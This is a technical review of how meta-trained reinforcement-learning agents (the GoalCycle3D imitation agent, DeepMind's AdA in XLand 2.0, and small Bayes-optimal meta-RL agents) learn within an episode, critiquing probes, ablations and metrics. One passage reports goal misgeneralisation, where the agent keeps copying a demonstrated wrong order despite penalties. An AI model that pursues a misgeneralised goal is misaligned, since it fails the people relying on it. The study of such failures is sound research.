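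The expert is usually a scripted bot that knows the order. For some tests, the researchers replaced it with recorded runs by one member of their team.

The agent senses its surroundings through 196 rays, each of which detects what it hits and the distance to it. It also receives its previous reward, unlike the policy of the 2021 XLand agent. This information goes into an LSTM with 512 outputs, which the researchers call the agent's "belief". The policy uses these outputs to select actions.

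### Measuring following and recall

An agent that trails behind the expert can score well without learning the order. To separate following from recall, the researchers compared the agent's scores in three conditions: with the expert present throughout (A_full), with the expert removed halfway (A_half), and with no expert at all (A_solo). If E is the expert's own score, the cultural transmission metric is

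CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo) / E.

The table applies it to four imaginary agents, with an expert that scores 20.

| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows perfectly, remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Solves the task without help | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows and remembers imperfectly | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.75 |

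The first and last agents get the same value, although only one of them remembers anything. The researchers acknowledged this weakness and tested recall separately. They ran the agent for ten consecutive blocks of 900 steps without resetting the world, and removed the expert after the first block. The agent kept scoring well for several blocks, even though its training episodes had lasted only two. An agent whose expert never left during training could not continue the task alone.

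The two correct directions allowed a further test, borrowed from research on animal imitation. The episodes in each pair differed only in the direction the expert showed. If the agent were working out the order for itself, its direction should not depend on the expert's. Over 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the expert's direction, which is strong evidence that it takes its route from the expert.

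The agent also copies mistakes. In one episode, the bot demonstrated a wrong order and left, and the agent kept repeating that order. Its inputs included the penalties, so it had the information to notice the mistake. Bhoopchand and colleagues class this as goal misgeneralisation. The experts in training were nearly perfect, so copying the expert's route and maximising reward had always required the same behaviour.

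### What training had to include

When the researchers trained an agent in a small empty world with four spheres, its CT stayed low at first, rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the expert, and approached 1 as it learned to remember. CT then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. By this point the agent could find the order by trial and error and no longer needed the expert.

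For their main agent, the researchers avoided that last phase by making the tasks harder as the agent improved. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, controls seven task properties, including the size of the world and the speed of the bot. It widens a property's range when CT exceeds 0.85 and narrows it when CT falls below 0.75. The resulting agent reached a CT of 0.85 on hand-authored tasks with four spheres in an empty world. The agent is designed to depend on a demonstration, and it failed in the episode the researchers show without a bot.

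Training also used expert dropout, which makes the expert vanish and reappear at random, and an attention loss, which penalises the network for mispredicting where the expert is relative to the agent. The simulator supplies the true position for this loss, but the agent never receives it as an input.

The researchers then ran training ablations, with ten random seeds for each version. They tested the first four changes below in simple worlds with five spheres, and the last two in complex worlds.

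| Change to training | Result |
|---|---|
| No expert, and therefore no dropout or attention loss | Score and CT of 0; the agent learned to avoid the spheres |
| No memory | Score and CT of 0 |
| No attention loss | Score and CT of 0; the agent ignored the expert |
| Expert always present | Faster early gains in score, but lower CT and no recall |
| Task difficulty varied at random, without adapting to the agent | About half the CT of the full method |
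| Hardest tasks from the start | The agent barely learned |

The memory ablation is weaker evidence about recall than it seems. Following a visible expert should take little memory, yet the agent without memory scored nothing even in training, so removing the memory prevented it from learning the task at all. The comparison with the agent whose expert never left during training does isolate recall, because that agent had the same network and still learned to follow. It shows that having a memory was not enough, and that training also had to include periods when remembering helped.

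### The social neuron

To test whether the memory encodes the expert's presence, the researchers ran trained agents for 200 episodes in which the expert disappeared at a random time. They recorded the 512 memory outputs at every step, labelled each step by whether the expert was present, and fitted a probe to 70% of the data.

This probe multiplies each memory output by an attention weight and passes the results through a linear layer. The attention weights add up to 1, so an even spread would give each neuron about 0.002. The researchers called a neuron "social" if its weight exceeded 0.05. According to the supplement to the journal version, the few neurons that qualified held over 90% of the total weight. In the episodes shown, these neurons' activations change sharply in size or sign when the expert vanishes.

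The researchers fitted the same kind of probe to three agents: the full one, one trained without automatic domain randomisation, and one trained with neither automatic domain randomisation nor the attention loss. They described the probe's accuracy as high for the first two agents and low for the third, but gave the values only in a chart. The third agent had no social neurons.

The probe's high accuracy needs a stricter baseline than guessing, because elapsed time alone can help predict whether the expert is present. If the expert leaves once, at a time equally likely to fall anywhere in the episode, answering "present" in the first half and "absent" in the second would be right 75% of the time. The abrupt change in the neurons' activity makes it unlikely that they only track elapsed time, but the researchers' control, which fed the probe random activations, does not rule this out. The researchers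 also appear to have split the data by step rather than by episode, which would inflate the accuracy.

The expert's presence is still harder to represent than, for example, whether the 2021 agent was holding an object. Neighbouring rays are more than 25 degrees apart horizontally, so an expert ten metres away can fall between them, and an obstacle can hide the expert. The memory has to combine readings from several moments to register that the expert is still present.

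Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that the attention loss is at least partly responsible for the social neurons. This is plausible, since the loss trained the memory to encode the expert's position. But the loss was off whenever the agent was alone, so nothing directly trained the memory to signal the expert's absence. Comparing the agents can't show how much the loss contributed, because the agent trained without it never learned the task, and an agent that doesn't use an expert gains little from tracking one.

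#### What the interventions changed

The researchers ran two tests on the social neurons, which they call causal interventions. In one, they replaced the social neurons' recorded activations with random values. In the other, they kept those activations and randomised all the rest. They then measured how well the probe could still detect whether the expert was present.

Both tests changed the data given to the probe. Neither version of the paper reports altering a neuron in a running agent, so the experiments do not show whether the social neurons affect what the agent does. The chart caption in the 2022 preprint refers to how "impactful" the neurons are "on task performance", but the chart shows only the probe's performance. The journal version drops the phrase.

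The researchers report that the social neurons can reliably predict the expert's presence on their own, but the rest of the memory may also hold this information. If 50 neurons all encoded the expert's presence and the probe used only two of them, randomising those two would ruin its predictions even though the other 48 still carried the signal. Fitting a new probe without the social neurons would show whether the information is confined to them.

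The researchers found that ten runs with different seeds broadly agreed on which neurons were social. Neurons in separately trained networks have no common numbering, so these runs probably fitted the probe ten times to the same agents. If so, the agreement shows that the probe is stable, but not that another agent trained in the same way would have a social neuron.

In one episode that would suit a real intervention, the bot switched to a wrong order halfway through but stayed in view, and the agent followed it. When the bot instead left after a correct demonstration, the agent kept to the correct order. Researchers could repeat the first episode and hold the social neurons at their "expert absent" values from the moment the bot goes wrong. If the agent uses these neurons to decide between following and remembering, it should ignore the bot and continue in the correct order.

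### The goal neuron

The researchers found a second neuron by looking for activity that varied strongly over an episode. This neuron, number 123 in the full agent's memory, which they named the goal neuron, becomes active when the agent enters a sphere, stays active while the agent is inside, and falls back to around zero when the agent leaves. They illustrated its behaviour with single episodes and reported no accuracy for it.

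The neuron also responds when the agent enters a wrong sphere, or enters the same sphere twice and gets no reward the second time, so it does not signal a correct choice, although its name could suggest that. It stays responsive after the expert has left.

The preprint reports further observations that the journal version omits. When the agent was alone, the neuron responded less to spheres that brought a penalty or no reward, but penalties did not weaken the response when the expert was present. The neuron's activity also dipped slightly just before the agent left a sphere. The researchers hypothesise that the neuron anticipates reward and is related to "decisiveness and intention".

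A simpler explanation is that the neuron mostly signals that the agent is inside a sphere. The spheres are four to seven metres across and block the agent's rays, so entering one probably changes many of the sensor's readings at once. Passing on that change could produce most of the neuron's activity. The weaker response to unrewarded spheres fits this explanation less well, but the previous reward is also an input and could lower the activity directly. To test for anticipation, researchers would have to compare many visits to correct and incorrect spheres, using the neuron's activity before any reward or penalty arrives.

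### What the neurons leave out

These findings are more specific than the 2021 activation maps because a social neuron, unlike a map unit, is a part of the network that a researcher could switch off. Whether the expert is present also matters for learning within an episode, because the agent can gather information while the expert is there but must rely on memory when it is absent.

Bhoopchand and colleagues also describe the trained network as a state machine capable of approximately optimal learning from an expert, and the two neurons as part of the "sufficient statistics" that drive it. Sufficient statistics summarize past observations and contain everything needed to act well. The expert's presence could well belong in such a summary, but the essential item is the order of the spheres. The two neurons cannot encode that order, because five spheres have 24 possible cyclic orders and two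 yes-or-no signals can distinguish only four cases.

The order must therefore be stored elsewhere in the memory. It may be spread across many of the 512 outputs, or it may be in the LSTM's cell state, a second set of numbers that an LSTM carries from step to step. The researchers did not report examining the cell state or trying to decode the order. A probe could be trained to predict, when the expert is gone, which sphere the agent will visit after the next one. The next sphere itself would be too easy to predict, because the agent is already heading towards it.

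The form of the memory is also unclear. The agent may remember a sequence of colours (such as red, blue, green, yellow) or a route through the terrain that passes through the spheres in that order. The researchers say that their experiments don't distinguish these possibilities, and they propose moving the spheres when the expert leaves while keeping the order the same. An agent that remembers colours should find the spheres in their new places and carry on, whereas one that remembers a route should head for where they used to be.

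## How the Adaptive Agent learns within an episode (2023)

The agent trained in GoalCycle3D needed an expert to show it the order of the spheres, whereas DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) has to discover the hidden part of a task by itself over several attempts. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the paper on AdA, says that the agent displays "hypothesis-driven exploration". Taken literally, this means that AdA has ideas about what the hidden rules might be and acts to find out which is right. The evidence comes from behaviour and training ablations. The paper and its appendices do not decode any activations, so AdA has no counterpart to the maps of goal information in the 2021 XLand agent.

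### Rules that change how objects behave

XLand 2.0 keeps the combination of game, world and co-players that Stooke and colleagues introduced, and adds production rules. Each rule has a condition, which is a single predicate, and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it disappear and the new ones appear. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come within a metre of each other. If the list is empty, the sphere and cube disappear without being replaced.

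The goals are simpler than in XLand 1.0 because each is a single predicate, which may be negated. The hard part is producing the objects that the goal mentions. To create a single-player task, a program picks a goal and builds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in sequence. It then adds as many as ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which use up objects without producing anything useful. An agent that triggers every rule it can will often make the task impossible.

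AdA receives an encoded list of the rules, but the program hides parts of it at random, in one of three ways:

- it hides a whole rule, so that AdA knows only that the rule exists;
- it replaces an object with a numbered placeholder wherever that object appears in the rules;
- it hides a predicate, so that AdA knows which objects matter but not, for example, whether they have to touch.

A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps. Each training episode had one to six trials of the same task. Between trials the world returns to its starting state, except that the agent faces a random direction.

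XLand 2.0 partly addresses the objection from the 2021 debate that XLand's physics never changed. The rules for what happens when objects touch, such as a sphere and a cube, now differ between tasks, but gravity and collisions stay the same and every rule has the same form. Four shapes in three colours give 12 kinds of object and only 78 possible pairs. The largest training pool contained 500,000 games, so AdA had almost certainly met every pair in many different rules. In a new test task, it has to find out which rules apply, but it has long experience of rules of that type.

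### From a dead end to a faster route

The team's main illustration is a hand-authored task called Wrong Pair Disappears. The goal is to hold a black cube, but the world contains none at the start. Two hidden rules, which have one object in common, apply to objects A, B and C as follows:

| Objects that touch | What happens |
|---|---|
| A and B | They turn into a black cube |
| B and C | Both vanish, which leaves no way to make the cube |
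| A and C | Nothing |

The terrain includes ledges that the agent can drop from but not climb back up, and it often can't see far.

The conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* gives the scores for one episode of three 20-second trials. In the first trial, AdA ran into the dead end and scored 0. In the second, it made the cube and scored 13. In the third, it made the cube again by a more efficient route and scored 16. The team calls these stages exploration, success and refinement. On average, AdA's last-trial score on this task rises with the number of trials, and with eight trials it is close to the score of a copy that DeepMind trained further on the hand-authored tasks. According to the paper's website, the recordings there show common patterns of behaviour that do not occur in every episode.

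To improve from 0 to 13, AdA had to try a different pair after the failure. It could then improve from 13 to 16 without learning more about the rules, just by reaching the same objects sooner.

### What enters the agent's memory

AdA receives much the same inputs as the 2021 agent, plus the visible parts of the rules, its previous reward, the time left and the number of trials left.

AdA receives reward directly as an input, whereas the 2021 policy had to recognise success from the scene. Decoding "I am being rewarded" from AdA's activations would therefore reveal little. The reward input also makes a very simple strategy possible, which is to repeat whatever led to reward last time.

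All of these inputs pass into AdA's memory, a Transformer-XL with six layers. Each layer can directly look up stored results from the previous 300 steps, the maximum length of one trial. Those results contain information from earlier steps, so information can in theory travel back 300 steps per layer, or 1,800 steps (six maximum-length trials) in total.

The learning algorithm, Muesli, trains AdA to predict its rewards, values and actions up to four steps ahead, which is why the team calls the method model-based. Four steps take about half a second, which is much too short to simulate carrying one object to another, so the predictions are not evidence that AdA imagines the result of an experiment before performing it.

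Training also gave AdA little incentive to give up immediate reward for information it could use later. The training objective discounted future reward by 1% per step, including across trials, so a reward one full trial away counted for about 22% of an immediate one when trials lasted 20 seconds and about 5% when they lasted 40.

The team checked whether AdA explores more when it has more time to benefit. Its first-trial scores were almost identical in episodes with one trial and episodes with eight, even though its inputs include the number of trials left. An agent that planned its experiments might accept a lower score in the first of eight trials to learn more. The team says that AdA's behaviour may be optimal for XLand 2.0 or may reflect a limitation of the training. The result suggests that AdA explores mainly by trying to earn reward straight away and gains information as a by-product,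 although equal scores don't prove that its behaviour was the same. In Wrong Pair Disappears, exploring for information looks the same as seeking reward, because trying out pairs is the only way to earn any.

### How much it improves

The team tested the single-player AdA agent on 1,000 generated tasks whose combinations of goal and rules did not occur in training. They divided AdA's reward in the last trial by the reward of a reference agent, an earlier copy of AdA that had extra training on the test tasks.

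| Measure | One trial | 13 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| Score reached or exceeded on 80% of tasks | 0.04 | 0.61 |

On its first attempt, AdA earned some reward on 88% of the tasks. It did as well with one trial as an agent trained only on single-trial episodes, so learning to use repeated trials did not harm its zero-shot performance. Its performance improved most between one trial and two.

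The team reports that AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks. This figure appears to come from a chart that sorts the scores separately for each number of trials, which can't show whether any particular task improved. Suppose two tasks score 0.2 and 0.6 with one trial, then 0.7 and 0.3 with 13 trials. The sorted scores rise from 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.7, even though the second task got worse. The gains are large enough that most tasks must have improved, but the exact share is less certain.

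It is also unclear how much of the gain came from learning the hidden rules. The world is the same in every trial, so AdA can benefit from remembering where things are. Five of the 30 single-player hand-authored tasks have no production rules and test only this kind of memory. The team does not report how much AdA improved on generated tasks with fully visible rules compared with those with hidden rules. That comparison would roughly separate the effect of learning the rules from that of remembering locations.

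The team trained a separate agent for two-player tasks in which both players have the same goal. Pairs of these agents did much better than one agent with a partner that acted at random. The team takes this as a sign that the pairs divided the labour, but two competent players who ignored each other would also have an advantage over one player with a random partner. A task in which an opaque wall separates the players gives better evidence. They have to pass three objects over the wall in a set order, which neither can do alone, and their scores rose with more trials.

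### The comparison with people

DeepMind recruited 100 people to play the 30 single-player hand-authored tasks. They first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the mechanics of XLand. Since people can't forget a task and start again, each person played each task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. This gave about 19 results for every combination of task and number of trials.

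Median scores rose with more trials for both people and AdA. The absolute scores are hard to compare because people played over a network connection and some reported lag. The team therefore also compared scores rescaled to each group's own range, and on this measure AdA's curve lies above the human one. Rescaling removes any difference in how well the two groups played, leaving only how quickly each approached its own best level. This comparison supports the claim that AdA adapts over a similar number of trials to people, but it does not show whether they adapt in the same way.

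AdA and the human players also had very different preparation. AdA had trained for 100 billion steps in XLand. The people had their 23 practice tasks and their knowledge from outside the game, and they could study the visible rules for as long as they liked before each trial.

In one exception, Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but they vanish if the player lifts or touches them. The solution is an unusual method, pushing them with a third object. People could do this but AdA could not, and even a copy of AdA with extra training on the hand-authored tasks failed. The team points out that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. In another exception, a version of Small Workstation, the rules are all visible, but the player has to combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking them off. AdA solved this task and people did not, probably because it demands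 very precise control.

### What the training ablations support

The team trained further agents with one feature changed at a time. The table gives the main comparisons.

| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Memory: plain recurrent network, recurrent network with attention, or Transformer-XL | The plain network did not adapt. Adding attention recovered most of the Transformer's performance |
| Selection of training tasks: random, no-op filtering or prioritised level replay | Both selection methods did far better than random choice. Prioritised level replay did best, especially with many trials |
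| Number of training tasks: 200 million or 25 billion | More tasks gave higher scores, particularly with a larger network |
| Transformer size: 6 million to 265 million weights | Larger networks scored higher after the same number of training steps |
| Memory length: 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memories gave higher scores |
| A trained teacher to imitate for the first 4 billion steps | The 265-million-weight network did worse than a 23-million-weight one without a teacher, and better with one |

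No-op filtering, adapted from the 2021 agent's dynamic task generation, compares AdA with a policy that does nothing. Prioritised level replay archives the tasks on which AdA's value estimates are least accurate in the last trial.

The teacher result is a reason to doubt the team's conclusion, drawn from the memory comparison, that recurrent networks "are not capable of adaptation" in this task space. The largest Transformer also performed poorly without a teacher, but did well with one. A low score can therefore mean that training failed to find a good solution that the network could have carried out. The plain recurrent network had no teacher, and the team does not report training one with a teacher. Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent also had a plain recurrent memory, and with help from an expert it learned to remember a hidden order in a 3D world. The safer conclusion is that attention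 makes it much easier for training to produce an agent that uses its earlier experience.

This conclusion still doesn't establish what AdA retrieves through attention. It might retrieve its last failure, the location of an object or the moment it last earned reward. Researchers could record which past steps the network attends to just before it chooses a pair of objects, much as Jaderberg and colleagues recorded the memory lookups of their Capture the Flag agent.

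The selection methods and the teacher, like dynamic task generation in 2021, operate only during training, so they show what kind of experience produces an adaptive agent. The benefit of more training tasks is more direct evidence about the learned procedure. It suggests that agents trained on a smaller pool learn habits specific to those tasks, which the team describes as overfitting.

The team reports that scores rise more steeply with network size and memory length when the agent has more trials, and infers that scale helps adaptation more than zero-shot performance. But the charts plot a score y as −log(1 − y), which stretches differences near the top of the scale. An improvement from 0.8 to 0.9 looks as large as one from 0 to 0.5, because each halves the remaining shortfall from 1. Scores are higher with more trials, so a steeper line there can represent a smaller gain in points. The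 inference holds if gains are judged by the share of the shortfall they remove.

The advantage of larger networks also shrinks when all networks use the same total amount of computation. In that comparison, performance peaked at around 57 million Transformer weights.

The team trained each version in its ablations once, with a single random seed. To justify this, it trained one version of AdA five times. The standard deviation of the median score was at most 0.04, and the team says the differences in its ablations were much larger than one standard deviation. This is a reasonable check for the complete method, but training could be less stable for the versions that performed badly, such as the plain recurrent network. The five agents may also have learned different procedures despite their similar scores.

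### Whether AdA combines information from many trials

Agents trained on episodes of up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. The team then trained agents on up to 24 trials and lengthened the memory of some of them from 1,800 to 7,200 steps. To do this without extra computation, it added a recurrent network that summarises the recent past at each step, and stored only every fourth summary in the Transformer's memory. The recurrent network made little difference by itself. Training on more trials helped most, and the longer memory helped further. The resulting agents kept improving in episodes of more than 30 minutes.

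The team concludes that AdA uses "long-term knowledge integrated into memory across many trials" rather than merely following a simple strategy based on the previous trial. It reasons that a longer memory would not help an agent that needed only the most recent trial.

But the longer memory also improves access to that trial. Near the end of a 40-second trial, the start of the previous one is almost 600 steps in the past, and with the original memory the agent can look up only 300 steps directly. Storing every fourth summary extends direct lookup to 1,200 steps, enough to cover the whole previous trial. The team found that AdA makes better use of information it can look up directly. In five-trial episodes, scores kept rising as the memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though those episodes last at most 1,500 steps. An agent that used only the previous trial could therefore still have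 gained from the longer memory. Comparing the two memories on 10-second trials would help test this, because the original memory already covers several trials of that length.

An agent could also improve steadily without a record of many trials. It could repeat its last successful route with small changes and keep those that make it faster, so that its latest attempt would contain all its progress.

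The question is hard to settle from scores, as the hand-authored task 3 Spheres Jumbled shows. Holding the right one of three spheres creates the goal object, and a 10-second trial leaves time to reach only one sphere. If each sphere is equally likely to be the right one and the agent always returns to a sphere that worked, its chance of choosing correctly in each trial depends on what it remembers of its failures, as the table shows.

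| What the agent remembers and does | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers nothing and chooses at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Remembers the last trial and avoids that sphere | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| Remembers the last trial and tries the spheres in a fixed order | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Remembers every trial and avoids all failed spheres | 33% | 67% | 100% |

An agent that tries the spheres in a fixed order does as well as one that remembers everything, because it needs to remember only the last sphere to know which comes next. To tell the two agents apart, researchers would have to disrupt the order by choosing the spheres for the first two trials. An agent that remembers both failures would then go to the remaining sphere, whichever two the researchers chose. Researchers could also rebuild AdA's memory from the previous trial alone and measure how much its next score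 falls. Deleting the older entries would not be enough, because the newer ones may already contain information from them.

### Learning from a demonstration

In the team's prompting experiments, a teacher (a copy of AdA with extra training on the hand-authored tasks) controlled the avatar for the first trial while AdA received the usual observations. AdA then played the remaining trials alone. Its median score was higher than without a demonstration for every number of trials, but lower than the teacher's.

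This is notable because AdA had never received such demonstrations in training. Its learned procedure can evidently use the results of actions that it did not choose. The benefit depended on the task:

- Demonstrations helped on short routes but not on long ones, probably because a long demonstration did not fit in memory.
- When the solution involved one or two rules, AdA usually triggered the right ones immediately afterwards.
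- When it involved three or more, AdA tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. An exception was a three-rule task in which the objects for the last step lay close together.

Six further tests used demonstrations by human experts. On two navigation tasks, AdA performed close to the best possible level and outperformed the human it had watched, so it was not simply replaying the demonstration. Demonstrations did not help with Spacer Tool.

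AdA might learn a rule from a demonstration ("these two objects make the cube") or only a route that happens to bring those objects together. The world is identical in the next trial, so either would let it repeat the result. Moving the objects after the demonstration would show which it had learned.

One pair of tasks exposed a bias. The agent can see its target from the starting point but loses sight of it before the path divides, with a black cube to the left and a yellow one to the right. Without a demonstration, AdA did worse in early trials when the goal was the yellow cube than when it was the black one. It tended to take the left path for several trials in a row without earning any reward. The team suggests that training had given AdA a preference either for black cubes or for going left, and swapping the two cubes would show which. After one demonstration, AdA reliably went to the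 yellow cube.

### Testing "hypothesis-driven exploration"

The team uses this phrase for episodes in which AdA tries different combinations of objects until it finds a solution or reaches a dead end. The team does not report how often AdA repeats a failed combination, or whether a failure changes which untried combination it chooses next.

AdA could produce the same three stages in Wrong Pair Disappears by trying pairs in an order it learned during training. For example, it might have learned to try nearby objects first, or black ones before yellow ones. After a failure it would move to the next pair, and after a reward it would repeat what it did. Its scores would still go from 0 to 13 to 16 without it considering what the rules might be. The yellow-cube task shows that AdA has preferences of this kind. It also shows that AdA can be slow to abandon a choice that has failed, which is hard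 to reconcile with careful hypothesis testing, at least in that task.

The closest thing to internal evidence in the appendices is an observation about AdA's value estimates. While developing its method for selecting training tasks, the team noted that these estimates tend to be less accurate in early trials, and attributed this to exploration. AdA's predictions of reward therefore seem to improve as it gains experience of a task. But reward is easier to predict for any agent that has begun to earn it consistently, whatever its strategy.

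Hypothesis testing would differ from crossing off failed pairs in that a result would change the agent's view of combinations it has not yet tried. Wrong Pair Disappears can't show whether AdA does this if A, B and C are the only objects. If AdA brings two of them together and gets no cube, the remaining two pairs are equally likely to be right, whether the objects vanish or nothing happens. This is true even in the easier version of the task, in which AdA knows that the two rules share an object. Reasoning about the rules then has no advantage over crossing off failed pairs.

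Adding a fourth object, D, would make the difference visible. The researchers could replace the names of the objects in the rules with numbered placeholders, as XLand 2.0 already allows, and compare two versions of the same world. In both, A and B touch and vanish in the first trial.

| Visible parts of the rules | What the agent can infer | Best pair to try next |
|---|---|---|
| ?1 touching ?2 makes a black cube; ?3 touching ?2 makes both vanish | Either A or B is part of the right pair | A or B with C or D, but never C with D |
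| ?1 touching ?2 makes a black cube; ?3 touching ?4 makes both vanish | Neither A nor B is part of the right pair | C with D |

The agent has seen the same event in both versions, but the correct next step is different. An agent that tried pairs in a fixed order would try the same pair next in both versions. One that chose at random among the untried pairs would pick C and D one time in five in either version. Only an agent whose choice depends on what the failure implies about the rules would avoid C and D in one version and try them next in the other.

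With the prompting method, the researchers could stage the first trial so that A and B always touch. They would also need to vary the objects' colours and positions across many tasks, so that a preference for black cubes or for the left side could not produce the pattern. If AdA passed, "hypothesis-driven" would be a fair description of its behaviour. The test would not show how AdA's network arrived at the choice. Researchers have used formal tests to study that question in smaller agents.

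## Identifying the learning algorithm in smaller meta-trained agents (2020–2026)

Researchers have mostly studied what a meta-trained memory computes in agents far smaller than AdA, partly because they lack access to the larger ones. XLand is not publicly available, as Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) point out in *XLand-MiniGrid*, and training AdA takes five weeks, which is too much for most academic laboratories. Brennan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Using Unity to Help Solve Reinforcement Learning*, add that outsiders can neither build on DeepMind's work nor check its results. DeepMind does not appear to have released the weights of the 2021 XLand agent or of AdA, and the weights would be of limited use without a world to run the agents in.

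The other reason is that the best way to learn some very simple tasks is known, so researchers can compare a trained agent's memory with an ideal learner's. They cannot do this for a typical XLand task.

### Open stand-ins for XLand

XLand-MiniGrid keeps XLand 2.0's production rules but moves them to a two-dimensional grid. In one task, the agent has to put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which turns both into a red circle, and then put the red circle next to a green circle. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle, it cannot finish the task in that trial. The agent receives codes for the nearby tiles and their colours, so it does not have to recognise objects from images. In the main experiments, it receives neither the goal nor the rules.

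The objects also start in new random positions in every trial, so an agent, unlike AdA, gains little from remembering them. Improvement over trials is therefore better evidence that the agent has learned the rules.

Nikulin and colleagues trained recurrent agents using Duan and colleagues' method and gave them 25 trials on each of 4,096 test tasks. The agents' scores were far from optimal, and on the most varied set of tasks they were still far from optimal after a trillion training steps, ten times as many as AdA had. The paper covers simulation speed, scores and generalisation, but does not analyse the agents' activations. Decoding those activations might reveal little about successful adaptation, because the agents adapt poorly.

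Brennan and colleagues built OpenXLand, a three-dimensional stand-in with six million terrains and six million sets of rules. But a richer world does not guarantee an agent worth analysing. *Alchemy* (2021) introduced a 3D environment in which the agent must discover how potions change stones. Two strong reinforcement learning agents mastered its basic mechanics but showed no appreciable sign of learning within an episode.

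### What an ideal learner remembers about a coin

Suppose someone flips a coin whose bias is unknown, and an agent has to predict each flip. At the start, every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This starting assumption is called a uniform prior. After two heads and one tail, a coin with probability θ of heads has weight θ²(1 − θ), because that is how probable it makes the observed flips. The chance that the next flip is heads is the weighted average of θ:

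∫ θ · θ²(1 − θ) dθ / ∫ θ²(1 − θ) dθ = (1/20) / (1/12) = 3/5.

In general, after h heads and t tails, the chance of heads is (h + 1) / (h + t + 2). The answer is 3/5 rather than 2/3 because the prior has the same effect as having already seen one head and one tail.

The formula uses only the counts of heads and tails, so the order of the flips doesn't matter. "Heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads" lead to the same prediction now and after any further flips, so an ideal memory can treat them as the same. Twenty flips have 1,048,576 possible sequences but only 21 possible counts of heads. The counts are a minimal sufficient statistic: they contain everything needed for the best prediction and nothing more. When part of the world is hidden, the equivalent summary is a belief state.

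An agent is Bayes-optimal if its predictions or actions give the best average result over the tasks it might face, given the prior and what it has observed. Meta-RL pushes agents towards this standard because it rewards a high average score over randomly drawn tasks, and a policy that maximised that average would by definition be Bayes-optimal for that mix of tasks. The standard therefore depends on what training rewards. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Bayes-optimal agents ignore risk and don't act differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge, but modified meta-training can make agents sensitive to both.

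None of this determines the form of the memory. A network could store every flip in order, count the heads for each prediction, and still output 3/5.

### The simulation test

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind compared the memories of trained networks with those of optimal agents on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, such as predicting coin flips, and some of these involved three outcomes or continuous quantities. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The agents were LSTM networks whose memory held 64 numbers for prediction and 512 for bandits.

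The researchers treated each agent as a state machine, a system that updates an internal state with each input and produces an output from it. One machine simulates another if a fixed translation turns the other machine's states into its own, so that both stay in step on the same inputs and give the same outputs. If each machine can simulate the other, they are computationally equivalent. Since the memories consist of continuous numbers, the researchers tested for approximate simulation:

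1. They gave the network and the ideal agent the same inputs. In the bandit tasks, the network chose the levers and the ideal agent received the resulting actions and rewards.
2. They recorded both agents' states and reduced the network's state to as many numbers as the ideal agent needs, between two and four. They kept the directions in which the state varied most, known as principal components.
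3. They trained a small neural network to translate one agent's states into the other's, using 500 episodes, and measured its error on 500 more.
4. They put each translated state into the second agent and compared its output with that of the first.
5. They repeated the procedure in the opposite direction.

The opposite direction matters because two networks can make identical predictions while storing different information. For example, one might count heads and tails while the other records the whole sequence.

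| | Counting network | Recording network |
|---|---|---|
| States after "HHT", "HTH" and "THH" | One shared state | Three different states |
| Prediction after each | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Translating network states into ideal ones | Works | Works |
| Translating ideal states into network ones | Works | Fails, because one ideal state would have to become three |

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. Ten separately trained networks also converged on ideal behaviour in much the same way. Translating from network to ideal agent gave low errors in both states and outputs, but translating in the opposite direction sometimes gave noticeably wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks kept distinctions the ideal agent ignores, as the recording network does. Training had not rewarded them for keeping a minimal memory.

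Their title claims more than the successful direction can support. The recording network also passes that half of the test, which requires only that the translator can recover the counts from the memory and that the network makes near-ideal predictions. The comparison of behaviour had already established the near-ideal predictions. Recovering the counts may not even require training, since untrained networks often had state errors about as low as trained ones. A large random network tends to give every history its own pattern of activity, from which a flexible translator can recover the counts.

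Translating from ideal agent to network is more demanding because it intervenes on activations, writing a state into the network and checking the output. But its failures have a second possible explanation. The translator set only the two to four largest components of the network's state, and the researchers fixed the rest at their averages. The components they kept accounted for 88% to 97% of the variation after training, depending on the task. If the network used some of the others to choose its output, the output would be wrong even if the network counted heads and tails perfectly.

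These networks seem to have learned ideal behaviour on simple tasks and kept enough information to support it, often in a less compact form than the ideal.

### Beliefs about which task the agent is in

In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) apply the idea of belief states to the recurrent agents of Duan and colleagues. They propose that such an agent's memory acts as a belief about which task it currently faces. On this view, the task's identity is the only hidden information in a meta-RL problem, and each reward is evidence about it.

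The researchers tested the proposal by comparing two agents. One kept its memory between trials as usual. The other lost its memory after every trial, but from the second trial onwards they told it which task it was in. If both did equally well and behaved alike, they reasoned, the first agent's memory must contain a belief about the task.

The first experiment resembled the earlier two-box example, with ten trials and two levers, one of which always gave a reward of 1. Both agents guessed on the first pull and chose correctly from then on, earning an average total reward of 9.5. In the second experiment, a reward lay at one end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it in the first trial and walked straight to it in the second.

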